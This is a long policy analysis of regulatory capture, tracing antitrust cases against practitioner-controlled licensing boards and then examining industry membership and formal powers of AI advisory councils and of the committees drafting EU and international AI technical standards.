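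His most basic objection is that capture can happen in many ways, so asking whether a board's members work in the industry is a crude test for it. The criticism is fair, because a board of conscientious dentists would fail the Court's test even though a board of full-time officials who take all their information from the industry would pass.

The majority's main answer is that immunity exists to protect a state's own choices, and calling a body an agency does not make its members' choices the state's. A state that wants to restrict competition has to take political responsibility for doing so. Cities get easier treatment because they answer to voters and regulate many fields, whereas a dental board regulates one field, in which its members earn their living. The Court had held in 1991 that a body with immunity does not lose it because someone alleges corruption, since courts should not examine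 officials' motives. Kennedy drew on that decision to argue that because courts won't examine them afterwards, they should check a body's structure before granting immunity.

Kennedy also agreed that states may want experts on their boards, and said states can keep those experts if they supervise them. The majority did not discuss the raisin growers' votes. One possible answer is that the raisin plans were subject to more review than the whitening letters, since by Alito's account a state commission could modify or reject each plan before the growers voted on it.

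The majority has the better argument about risk, since the North Carolina board behaved much as its members' interests would predict. Alito was right that the new rule would be hard to apply, but most of the trouble since has come from a different part of it, the question of what counts as supervision. Courts have seldom struggled to decide whether practitioners control a board. *Antitrust Immunity, State Administrative Law, and the Nature of the State* (Volokh, 2020) identified supervision as the issue that would decide whether the ruling was a real revolution or only a potential one.

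### What counts as supervision

The FTC's first big test after 2015 involved Louisiana's real estate appraisers. A 2010 federal law requires companies that arrange appraisals for lenders to pay "customary and reasonable" fees. The Louisiana board, which appraisers controlled, required fees at or above the median in surveys it had commissioned. It investigated companies that paid less and made them sign settlements promising to pay more. The FTC filed a complaint against the board in May 2017.

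Louisiana then tried to add the missing supervision. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the governor ordered a state commissioner to review the board's new fee rules and gave another state office power to approve, change or reject some of the board's enforcement actions. The board withdrew and readopted its fee rule, then sent it to the commissioner, the governor and the legislature, none of whom objected. In April 2018 the FTC ruled that this was only potential supervision. Nobody could show that the commissioner had analysed the rule's substance, and the commissioner's lawyer had said the commissioner could not reject it once the board had published it for comment. The legislature had held no hearings and taken no vote.

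The board went to court to stop the FTC's case, delaying the case for more than two years. It settled shortly before the trial was due to begin, without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's final order, which Orrick's *FTC prohibits Louisiana appraisal board from fixing prices* (2022) dates to April 2022, required the board to repeal its rule and bars it from setting appraisal fees.

Another Louisiana board, which regulates court reporters, also failed to show that the state supervised it. Certified reporters held six of its nine seats, and it banned all contracts between reporters and the parties to a lawsuit, which ruled out volume discounts. Veritext, a large national reporting company, sued. The board argued that the legislature could amend the law or veto its rules. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that this didn't count as supervision,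 because legislatures can always change the law. The court also noted that the agenda for a board meeting had included "How to increase rates?"

SmileDirectClub sold clear plastic aligners for straightening teeth. Its technicians scanned customers' mouths in shops, and licensed dentists reviewed the images remotely. Dental boards in Alabama and Georgia changed their rules to require a dentist to supervise such scans in person. SmileDirect sued in both states, and in 2019 both trial courts refused to dismiss its antitrust claims against the board members. Georgia's governor had signed a document certifying active supervision, but the judge there wanted evidence about whether the governor had received all the relevant facts and reviewed the rule properly, or had signed as a matter of routine.

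Alabama's board members appealed, and SmileDirect settled its case there in August 2021 (Perlman 2021, *SmileDirect Settles Case Over Alabama Dental Board Rules*). A month later the FTC announced its own complaint against the board and a settlement. The FTC said that no neutral official with the power to veto or change the board's rule had supervised the board. According to the FTC, the board agreed to stop obstructing remote aligner treatment, again without admitting a violation.

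Whether antitrust law reaches a board can depend heavily on the kind of decision the board makes, as a dispute in Texas shows. In January 2015 the Texas Medical Board issued an emergency rule requiring doctors to see patients in person before prescribing, and it adopted a permanent version in April. Teladoc, which connects patients with doctors by phone and video, sued fourteen board members. In December a federal judge refused to dismiss the case because the state did not actively supervise the board, according to Mintz's *Antitrust Suit Continues to Stymie New Texas Telemedicine Regulation* (2015). The board appealed, then withdrew the appeal. In 2017 the legislature dropped the requirement for a prior face-to-face meeting, the board revised its rules, and Teladoc ended its suit that November, as the lawyer Jennifer Ancona Semko recounts. No court decided whether the rule violated antitrust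 law.

The same board won a later case about alternative medicine, which concerned the discipline of individual doctors. An administrative law judge hears such disciplinary cases, and a court can review them. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Medical Board Immune from Antitrust Suit Over Alternative Medicine Services*, the court accepted those safeguards as active supervision. The result makes some sense, because a judge who hears one doctor's case examines the substance of the charge, while nobody comparable had examined the telemedicine rule.

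Some courts have been more lenient. Colorado's real estate commission, which has three brokers and two public members, disciplined a broker who sold services separately instead of as a full package. A Colorado appeals court rejected his antitrust defence in 2019, partly because the court saw no sign that the commission wanted to suppress competition. That reasoning fits badly with the Supreme Court's, which depends on who controls the board and who reviews its decisions rather than on what its members intended.

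A recent California ruling, *Calhoun v. California Interscholastic Federation*, concerns high school sports rather than licensing. BakerHostetler's *NIL Rules Held Outside Scope of State Action Exemption* explains that the federation kept its antitrust immunity for its amateurism and transfer rules, but lost it for a ban on athletes mentioning their schools when they license their names and images. The ruling shows that a private regulatory body like the federation can sometimes have immunity, and that immunity applies rule by rule.

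### How many boards have lost, and who pays

At least six of the 1,790 boards Allensworth counted have lost or given way on these questions. Only North Carolina's dental board lost on both immunity and harm to competition. Louisiana's appraisers board and Alabama's dental board settled with the FTC. Courts refused immunity to Louisiana's court reporting board, the Texas Medical Board and the members of Georgia's dental board, though only at an early stage in the last two cases. The number affected is probably higher, because other boards may have quietly dropped a rule when someone threatened to sue.

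Individual members have faced little financial risk. The North Carolina case involved no damages claim, and the Supreme Court left open whether board members could ever owe damages. It added that states may pay for members' legal defence and cover any damages awarded against them. In the SmileDirect cases, both judges dismissed the claims against the boards themselves because of sovereign immunity, the separate rule that generally protects a state from suits in federal court. They also dismissed every damages claim against the members. Only a claim for a court order against the members in their official roles survived, and such an order could make them drop the rule but not pay for its past effects.

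The American Antitrust Institute (2018), a think tank that favours strong enforcement, concluded that fears of triple damages were "unsubstantiated" and found no evidence in the cases that boards had wrongly faced them. That should ease Breyer's worry about frightening doctors off medical boards, and Breyer joined the majority. Some risk remains, however, because a Pittsburgh real estate company pursued its own antitrust suit against the Louisiana appraisers' board after the settlement. The board argued in 2022 that the FTC's order had left nothing to decide (Dixon, 2022, *La. Real Estate Board Says FTC Decision Moots Antitrust Row*).

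Small penalties also give states little reason to change. Polk (2025), in *A decade later, state licensing boards still rig the system*, reports that by February 2025 no state dental board had reduced its share of practitioners since the ruling, and three had increased it. Polk works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which sues over licensing rules, but the number of seats practitioners hold is easy to check. Several states changed how officials review their boards, although Polk regards most of that review as a rubber stamp.

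### Private groups and advisory bodies

State-action immunity protects private groups only when a state has made their conduct its own. The doctrine comes from respect for state sovereignty, which a private group acting on its own does not have. The justices agreed on this. Alito objected that the majority had treated a real state agency like a private trade association, but he accepted that an association would need both clear articulation and active supervision. He also cited a 1904 case in which a company could not defend its monopoly on the ground that a state had chartered it.

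Federal approval does not easily confer antitrust immunity. Louisiana's appraisers argued that the 2010 federal law on appraisal fees excused their rule. The FTC rejected that argument in its *Analysis of Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* because the board could have obeyed both laws. A federal mandate helps only where a board cannot follow it without violating antitrust law. So an authority that AI companies set up for themselves would start without immunity, and its liability would depend on how courts have treated private standards.

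The FTC's staff say that a state can generally avoid conflict with antitrust law by creating boards that only advise. If a panel of dentists recommends a ban on whitening kiosks and the legislature enacts it, the restraint is the legislature's act, and *Parker* protects it even if the advice was self-interested. Competitors are also mostly free to lobby the government together.

The body must, however, confine itself to advising the government. The North Carolina board's letters to whitening providers had no legal force, but the recipients believed they did, and the kiosks closed. An advisory panel that wrote to cloud providers urging them not to serve a particular AI company would run a similar antitrust risk, whatever its founding document called it.

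Antitrust law therefore offers little protection when an official adopts practitioners' advice without checking it. The FTC's staff would look behind a licensing board's formal votes to see whether practitioners actually made the decision. Courts have no similar reason to look behind a statute, and under *Parker* they should not do so.

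## Who sits on government AI advisory bodies, and what can those bodies decide?

Antitrust law mostly doesn't restrict advice to governments, so any safeguard against self-interested advice has to come from the advisory body's own rules on membership, openness and powers. The United States, Canada, the European Union and the United Nations have all set up such bodies for AI. Some consist largely of technology chief executives, and one excludes anyone who works for an AI provider.

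In these counts, industry members are people who run, work for or founded a company that develops AI or sells the chips, computers, cloud services or software that AI runs on. Venture investors who fund such companies also count, because their income depends on the same firms. Executives from other businesses, such as airlines and banks, form a separate group. Academics count as independent if their main employer is a university or research institute, even if a company also pays them. A second figure adds academics with known company ties to the industry's share.

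### Three American councils

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as telecommunications, power grids and health care. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) allowed up to 35 members plus the secretary of homeland security, who chaired the board without a vote. The secretary chose the members and could dismiss them at any time. The board could only submit information, advice and recommendations to the secretary.

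DHS named 22 members to its AI safety board in April 2024, and Federal News Network's *DHS fills out AI safety board with big tech execs* lists them all. Ten came from the AI industry, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. Three more ran an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor. The other nine were three public officials, five people from civil rights groups, think tanks and other non-profits, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. Li also co-founded an AI company that year, and counting her as part of the AI industry brings its share of the board to half.

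The mix was odd for a board about infrastructure. Nobody on it ran an electricity grid, a water system or a hospital, so people selling AI heavily outnumbered those who would have to keep essential services working with it. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked Biden's order and ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees, including this board's.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is much older, and each president reshapes it. Trump's January 2025 order, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, allows it up to 24 members. Two are officials who chair it, and the president appoints the others from outside the federal government. They advise the president without pay.

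Trump named the first 13 outside members in March 2026. By the affiliations that Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists, eight of them belong to the AI industry:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, formerly president of Alphabet;
- Safra Catz and Larry Ellison of Oracle;
- Michael Dell of Dell, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD;
- the venture investor Marc Andreessen.

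Four others come from nuclear power, fusion, farm technology and cryptocurrency. Two of them run energy companies that could profit from data centres' demand for power, so eight is a conservative count. The physicist John Martinis is the only university scientist.

Earlier councils had a different makeup. Of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term, eight were university scientists and only two were chief executives. The other company members were research heads or chief technology officers, as company members usually were under other presidents. A research head may know more than a chief executive about how a system fails, and is usually less responsible for the share price, so expertise alone doesn't explain the change in membership. The White House has said it will appoint more members, which could alter the balance.

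In October 2026, a White House task force that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force commissioned the council to evaluate AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. It has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so the council advises a body that itself depends on the president to act.

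More than two weeks after the task force commissioned the report, the council had still not held its first meeting, according to *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. Unless Trump extends it, the council will expire under his order on 23 January 2027, almost three weeks before the task force's 120 days run out.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, creates a council of seven members. The governor appoints three, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the house appoint two each. The act calls for expertise in subjects such as AI, privacy and law, but it neither reserves seats for industry nor limits them. The council can study laws, report to the legislature and train state agencies, but it cannot issue binding rules or override an agency. One of its duties is to look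 for regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies, though the membership rules do not bar those companies' employees from serving.

### Canada, the European Union and the United Nations

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) lists its 13 members and their backgrounds. Four are from the AI industry. Ajay Agrawal and Jordan Jacobs co-founded investment firms, Sanja Fidler left Nvidia and started an AI company, and Michelle Zatlyn co-founded the internet company Cloudflare. Three others come from a pension fund, a bank and the consultancy McKinsey. Three are current or former public officials, and three are researchers or heads of research institutes.

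Gillian Hadfield, one of those researchers, is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, but also works part-time for Google and was a policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, according to Dino (2026), in *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation*. The number of industry members therefore depends on how academics are classified, and counting Hadfield as industry raises it from four to five.

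Other researchers on the council have a different dependence, on government funding. Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero has $300 million in backing from Canada and Germany, and Valérie Pisano runs the institute Mila, which has been negotiating for federal funding. These ties give them no stake in AI companies' profits, but could make them slower to criticise the government that appointed them. Formally, the council only advises, and ministers and departments remain accountable for decisions.

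The European Union separated scientific advice from the representation of interests. Its AI Act provides for a *scientific panel* of experts, with up to 60 seats under rules the European Commission adopted in 2025. The Commission selects the members, who must be independent of every provider of AI systems. Besides making recommendations, the panel can send the Commission a formal "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to.

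Companies have seats on the EU's *advisory forum*, which the Commission also appoints. The act doesn't fix the number of seats, but it requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small and large firms within the commercial group. Five public or technical bodies are permanent members, three of them European standard-setting organisations. The forum gives opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI board asks for them, and must publish a yearly report.

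The United Nations General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed 40 members in February 2026 from a list drawn up by the secretary-general. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel's reports summarise evidence but must not prescribe or recommend policy, so it is probably the weakest of these bodies on paper. Some members' ties have still caused a dispute.

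### The board California didn't get

The bodies described so far advise others, but California came close to creating one with a veto. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state senate: one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The speaker of the assembly would have chosen two academics, and the senate's rules committee would have chosen the other two members.

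A state agency would have drafted regulations each year to update which models the law covered and to set requirements for auditors, but none could have taken effect without the board's approval. Because a majority could have blocked a rule without persuading anyone else, the board would have been a regulator in the sense that matters for capture. The bill also barred members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. An employee with shares in a leading developer could therefore hardly have filled the industry seat, which seems meant for someone from a smaller firm or someone who had left the business. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody knows how appointments would have worked.

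| Body | Created | Seats | AI industry members | Who appoints | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS AI Safety and Security Board | April 2024; ended January 2025 | Up to 35, with 22 filled | 10 of 22 (45%); 11 with Li | Secretary of homeland security | Advice only |
| PCAST | January 2025; first outside members March 2026 | Up to 24, with 13 outside members and 2 officials | 8 of 13 outside members (62%) | President | Advice only |
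| Texas AI council | In force January 2026 | 7 | No quota or limit | Governor, lieutenant governor, speaker | Advice, reports and training; no binding rules |
| Canada's National Council on AI | October 2026 | 13 | 4 of 13 (31%); 5 with Hadfield | Prime minister | Advice only |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act, 2024 | Up to 60 | None permitted from AI providers | European Commission | Advice and formal alerts about risky models |
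| EU advisory forum | AI Act, 2024 | Not fixed | Balanced with non-commercial members | European Commission | Advice on request |
| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | 40 | No quota; at most two per affiliation | General Assembly | Evidence reports without policy prescriptions |
| California Board of Frontier Models | Vetoed September 2024 | 9 | 1 seat reserved | Governor, speaker, senate rules committee | Approval of regulations before they take effect |

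The two bodies with the most formal power, one in the EU and one proposed in California's vetoed bill, have the strictest rules against financial ties to AI companies. The two with the largest shares of industry members only advise. Eight bodies are too few to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if legislators worry less about conflicts of interest when a body only gives advice. Looser rules for advisory bodies are reasonable only if their advice has little effect.

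### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a general US law in force since 1972, applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders in order to get advice. It requires the membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work the committee has to do. It also requires measures to keep the appointing official and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice.

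Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a committee must announce its meetings, normally open them to the public, keep minutes and let people inspect its documents. A federal official must attend and can adjourn the meeting. The Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) announced a two-hour online meeting of Biden's council that anyone could watch, citing the act's requirement of public notice. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) records a discussion in November 2024 of a letter asking the president to give priority to federal research funding. Readers can see who argued for what and compare the advice with the adviser's interests.

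The balance rule is much harder to enforce. In 1983 a federal appeals court considered a complaint about a committee of business executives that President Reagan had asked to find savings in government. Anti-hunger groups objected that no member represented people who relied on food aid. The court let the membership stand because the committee's job was to apply private-sector management skills. In 2008 another appeals court refused to decide whether trade committees needed a public health representative, because it found no legal standard for judging balance. A government can therefore defend a lopsided committee by describing its task narrowly. That defence would be weaker for PCAST, because its task is broad and Trump's order calls for diverse perspectives, but a court might still decline to intervene.

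Some bodies are exempt from the act. The law that created DHS lets the secretary exempt its committees, and DHS exempted the AI board because of the "sensitive nature of the subject matter". That is a poor reason to exempt the whole board. It could justify closing some sessions, but the act already allows that. DHS still promised a balanced membership, but the exemption removed the act's requirements for balance and open meetings.

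DHS also made every member a "representative" and ruled out appointing them as special government employees, the usual status for outside experts who advise in their own right. Federal conflict-of-interest law can keep special government employees out of matters that affect their finances. Most of that law doesn't apply to representatives, because they openly speak for an interest. The label was accurate at least for the head of an AI company, but it also meant that the secretary received the companies' views as legitimate representation, with no conflict to manage.

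Groups can also avoid the act without an exemption. It doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, and in 2005 an appeals court held that outsiders who attend such a group's meetings don't count as members unless they have a vote or a veto. If only officials belong to the Super Intelligence Force, it can consult AI companies at length in private. Subcommittees that report to a parent committee can usually meet in private too. Trump's order allows PCAST to create such subcommittees, and PCAST can then adopt their work in a short public session.

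Companies may not need a committee to influence AI policy. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that executives and officials are settling that policy in closed meetings. In late September 2026, for example, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord endorses regular meetings among the companies to establish safety standards, and three of them are planning their own standards authority. Austin argues for more public participation and judges both executives and officials harshly, but the point about access is sound. Stricter rules for advisory councils could move the same conversations into meetings without minutes.

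### How advice gains influence

Setting the agenda is probably the most common route. The task force chose the three headings for PCAST's report, and none of them covers jobs, copyright or the market power of a few large developers. Within those headings, the council will decide which risks deserve attention and which remedies to propose. Under the heading of model control and accountability, executives of Meta and Oracle will help frame the question of how far their own industry should answer for its systems.

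The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of 15 members that Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were members. In 2021 it proposed raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year. A group of senators adopted the figure in 2024, and that November members of PCAST, another advisory body, called the senators' support encouraging, although Congress had not provided the money.

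Advisory bodies can influence policy by drafting the text, because officials tend to edit the draft they are given. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people, many from companies, to write ethics guidelines for AI. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote in 2019 that he had worked on a list of uses that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, industry members resisted the language, and the published version called these uses critical concerns instead. Metzinger was a disappointed participant, but he saw the wording change firsthand.

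The AI Act of 2024 cites by name the seven principles of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, so the group's advice clearly reached the law. But the act also bans harmful social scoring, which the group's guidelines had only listed as a concern. One reading is that elected legislators could go further than the group because they had time and their own staff. If so, capture of an advisory body does most damage when the officials receiving its advice cannot rework it.

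Governments' technical resources vary a lot. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the government institutes that the UK, the US and Japan set up to test advanced models. The UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. None of the three had regulatory powers. Some critics thought even these institutes had grown close enough to AI companies to affect their impartiality. Officials with technical staff can at least check what an adviser tells them, although those staff may rely on the companies for access to the models.

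Members also lend a body their authority. When DHS announced its board, the secretary stressed how accomplished its members were. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, written in consultation with the board, on who should be responsible for what when infrastructure operators use AI. A document backed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft is easier to present as practical, and harder for a smaller company or a critic to dismiss as uninformed. The non-profit members gave it a different kind of credibility, even though they were outnumbered.

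Early information benefits council members more than the government. Trump's order requires departments to give PCAST the information it asks for, as far as the law allows, and lets members apply for security clearances. An executive who learns which capabilities worry officials, or how the government plans to test for them, could prepare before competitors find out. There's no public evidence that anyone on the council has done this. Publishing documents promptly reduces the advantage, but classified material can't be published.

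### Where advice became policy

The strongest American case is the national security commission. Congress wrote several of its recommendations into the defence act that became law in January 2021, before the commission had published its final report. The commission backed a shared national computing resource for researchers, which the government began piloting in 2024. Four of the companies with people on the commission sell cloud computing, so they stood to gain. But Stanford academics had also campaigned for the resource, and universities were short of computing power. The commission's advice clearly influenced policy, but it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because nobody has shown that the policy moved away from the public interest.

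The commission's record also shows that the openness rules can have some effect. It had not been following the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. In June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the act applied, and the commission then had to open its meetings. There is no sign that this changed its recommendations much, though by then it had already done more than a year of work.

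The DHS board has had no visible effect on policy beyond the voluntary framework. The administration that received the framework left office two months later, and nobody has shown that an infrastructure operator changed its practices because of it. The Texas council and the UN panel are too new to judge. PCAST's report on AI risk will be a better test because readers can compare its recommendations with whatever the task force proposes.

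Canada's earlier task force shows how hard such comparisons are. In September 2025 the government appointed the temporary group to help shape its national AI strategy, alongside a standing council that had advised it since 2019, according to the Government of Canada (2025). Agrawal recommended ambitious national AI projects that would lead to wider infrastructure. Patrick Pichette, then a venture capitalist, wanted Canada to aim for the cheapest safe data centres in the world. The strategy came out in June 2026, with sovereign AI infrastructure among its goals, and both men now sit on the new national council, Pichette because he holds a government post. Their advice may have influenced the strategy. But a government that already wanted to build data centres would probably also have chosen advisers who wanted them, and the published record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

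## Who writes technical standards for AI, and whose interests do they reflect?

The EU bars employees of AI providers from its scientific panel, but not from the committee that drafts technical standards under the AI Act. Companies that follow those standards gain a legal advantage that the panel's advice cannot give them. Employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei have all worked on that committee.

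### How a private standard gains legal force

The AI Act uses general terms for many of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in schools, courts or critical infrastructure. For example, it requires a system's remaining risk to be "acceptable" but doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Since 1985 the EU has usually left such details of its product laws to European standard-setting bodies. The two writing standards for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC, are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.

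A harmonised standard is one that these bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission has accepted it, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat its product as meeting the legal duties the standard covers. A company can comply in some other way, but then it must show that its method is good enough. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the standard may be the only detailed test anyone applies before a system goes on sale.

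In February 2026 the European Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request. For AI it did so in 2023, before the act had passed, and issued an amended version in 2025.
2. The bodies' joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they don't draft or vote.
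3. The national standards bodies put the draft out for public comment and then vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the act and its own request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the presumption apply.

The Commission can refuse a standard at the fourth step. If the standards bodies' work is inadequate, the Commission can write its own rules instead, which the act calls common specifications. Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. But the Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard complies with the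 law. It can therefore reject a weak standard, but a lawful standard that suits the largest companies would probably pass.

For more than three years after first requesting AI standards, the European Commission had no finished one to cite. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission first cited one on 19 October 2026: EN 18286, which covers how providers of high-risk systems manage quality. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt expected the high-risk standards by the end of the year.

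Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the late standards were a key reason. The committee's slowness, whatever its cause, therefore gave more time to companies that do not want the duties.

### Who sits on the drafting committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish JTC 21's membership. The best-known count is in *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned their work on JTC 21, then added people whom others had named and a few from conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent.

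More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, most of which had only one. A few multinationals had several, including Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, with four current employees each. The group also counted members of the national committees that decide each country's position, where those committees publish membership lists. It cited an older study of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization.

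| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 38% companies, 17% consultancies | 16% | 9% | 143 people found online |
| French AI committee | More than half | 18% | 4% | Published information |
| British AI committee | More than half | About 20% | 2 of 89 members | Published information |
| Dutch AI committee | 30 of 52 members | Not reported | Fewer groups than branches of Philips | Published list |
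| ISO committees | About half, with consultants | Under 10% | 3% | 2004 study |

The JTC 21 list is incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 300 or more from over 20 countries. The method may also overstate the share of consultants, because they have a commercial reason to advertise their standards work on LinkedIn and civil servants do not, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect bias in who describes their work online. The counts for the national committees are more reliable because they come from the standards bodies' own information.

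In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group sent the experts a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the answers showed that more than half of the committee came from civil society, public authorities and universities or were "independents". The Commission gave the Ombudsman no response rate or breakdown, and the full results are on an internal platform. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

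Much of this disagreement may come from how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counts them with the companies, but a self-employed consultant could reasonably describe themselves as independent. Without the consultancies, companies account for 38 per cent of the group's list, which is compatible with the official claim. Outsiders can't settle the matter because consultants on the committee don't have to disclose who pays them. Gardhouse and colleagues, citing earlier academic work, also describe the membership as drawn largely from industry.

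### Why large companies have the advantage

Experts join JTC 21 mainly through national delegations. A company pays a membership fee to a national standards body and asks for a place, and it can do this in every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing people from seven countries, all with the same line manager, raise their hands to make much the same point. The source is anonymous, but Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also described employees of one company supporting each other from different delegations.

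Only the national delegations vote. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have a right under EU law to take part without voting. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed, which limits the job's power, but has some choice over when to speak and how firmly to argue.

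Having time to take part probably gives people more influence over a standard than formal rank does. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five did the writing. Companies can pay staff to take part for years, and those that already have an internal policy on a topic such as testing for bias can offer it as a first draft. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

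The EU tries to make up some of the difference with grants. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. The Commission says the grants cover most of these organisations' costs. But the money has to fund all their standards work, from building products to AI.

Secrecy makes any imbalance hard to see. The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended or where those people work, and its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission's officials sit in the meetings, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not hold documents showing the experts' affiliations.

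### Committees outside the EU system

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, run a joint worldwide committee on AI called SC 42. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated it, a vice president of Huawei's research arm was the chair, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. People who had worked on both SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 was more diverse. The organisations guaranteed a place in European standard-setting have no automatic right to join SC 42, and would need to find staff for a second set of meetings.

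SC 42's membership matters in Europe because CEN and CENELEC have agreed with ISO and the IEC to prioritize international standards that meet European needs. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Corporate representatives had edited six of the seven international texts for which the committee listed an editor.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, set up a consortium on AI safety in 2024. More than 200 organisations joined, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as well as universities and non-profits. Members contributed expertise through working groups, but NIST staff wrote the guidance, and NIST published both the guidance and the list of members. The companies therefore had less control over the text than they did in Europe,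 but the guidance is voluntary and creates no presumption like the European one.

### The code for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards cover high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, the AI Act relies for now on a Code of Practice, which model providers can sign and use to show that they comply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, chaired the drafting. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the process took nine months and involved more than a thousand people and organisations from industry, academia and civil society.

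These participants had unequal access. The AI Act invites model providers to take part in the drafting and gives other groups a supporting role. The providers also had workshops with the chairs that the others could not attend. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, found that the largest companies had structural advantages from early in the process. Gardhouse and colleagues also mention complaints about privileged access for leading American providers, but their source is an article that one of them co-wrote.

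The chairs needed to learn from providers what their models can do and how they test them, which is a good argument for separate workshops. But the chairs could have learned this and still published minutes of the sessions. The Code, published in July 2025, has 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, so the text was at least not mild enough to satisfy every large provider.

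### Did participation change the text?

The best evidence concerns quality management, the subject of the first standard to reach the Official Journal. SC 42 already had a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and an expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

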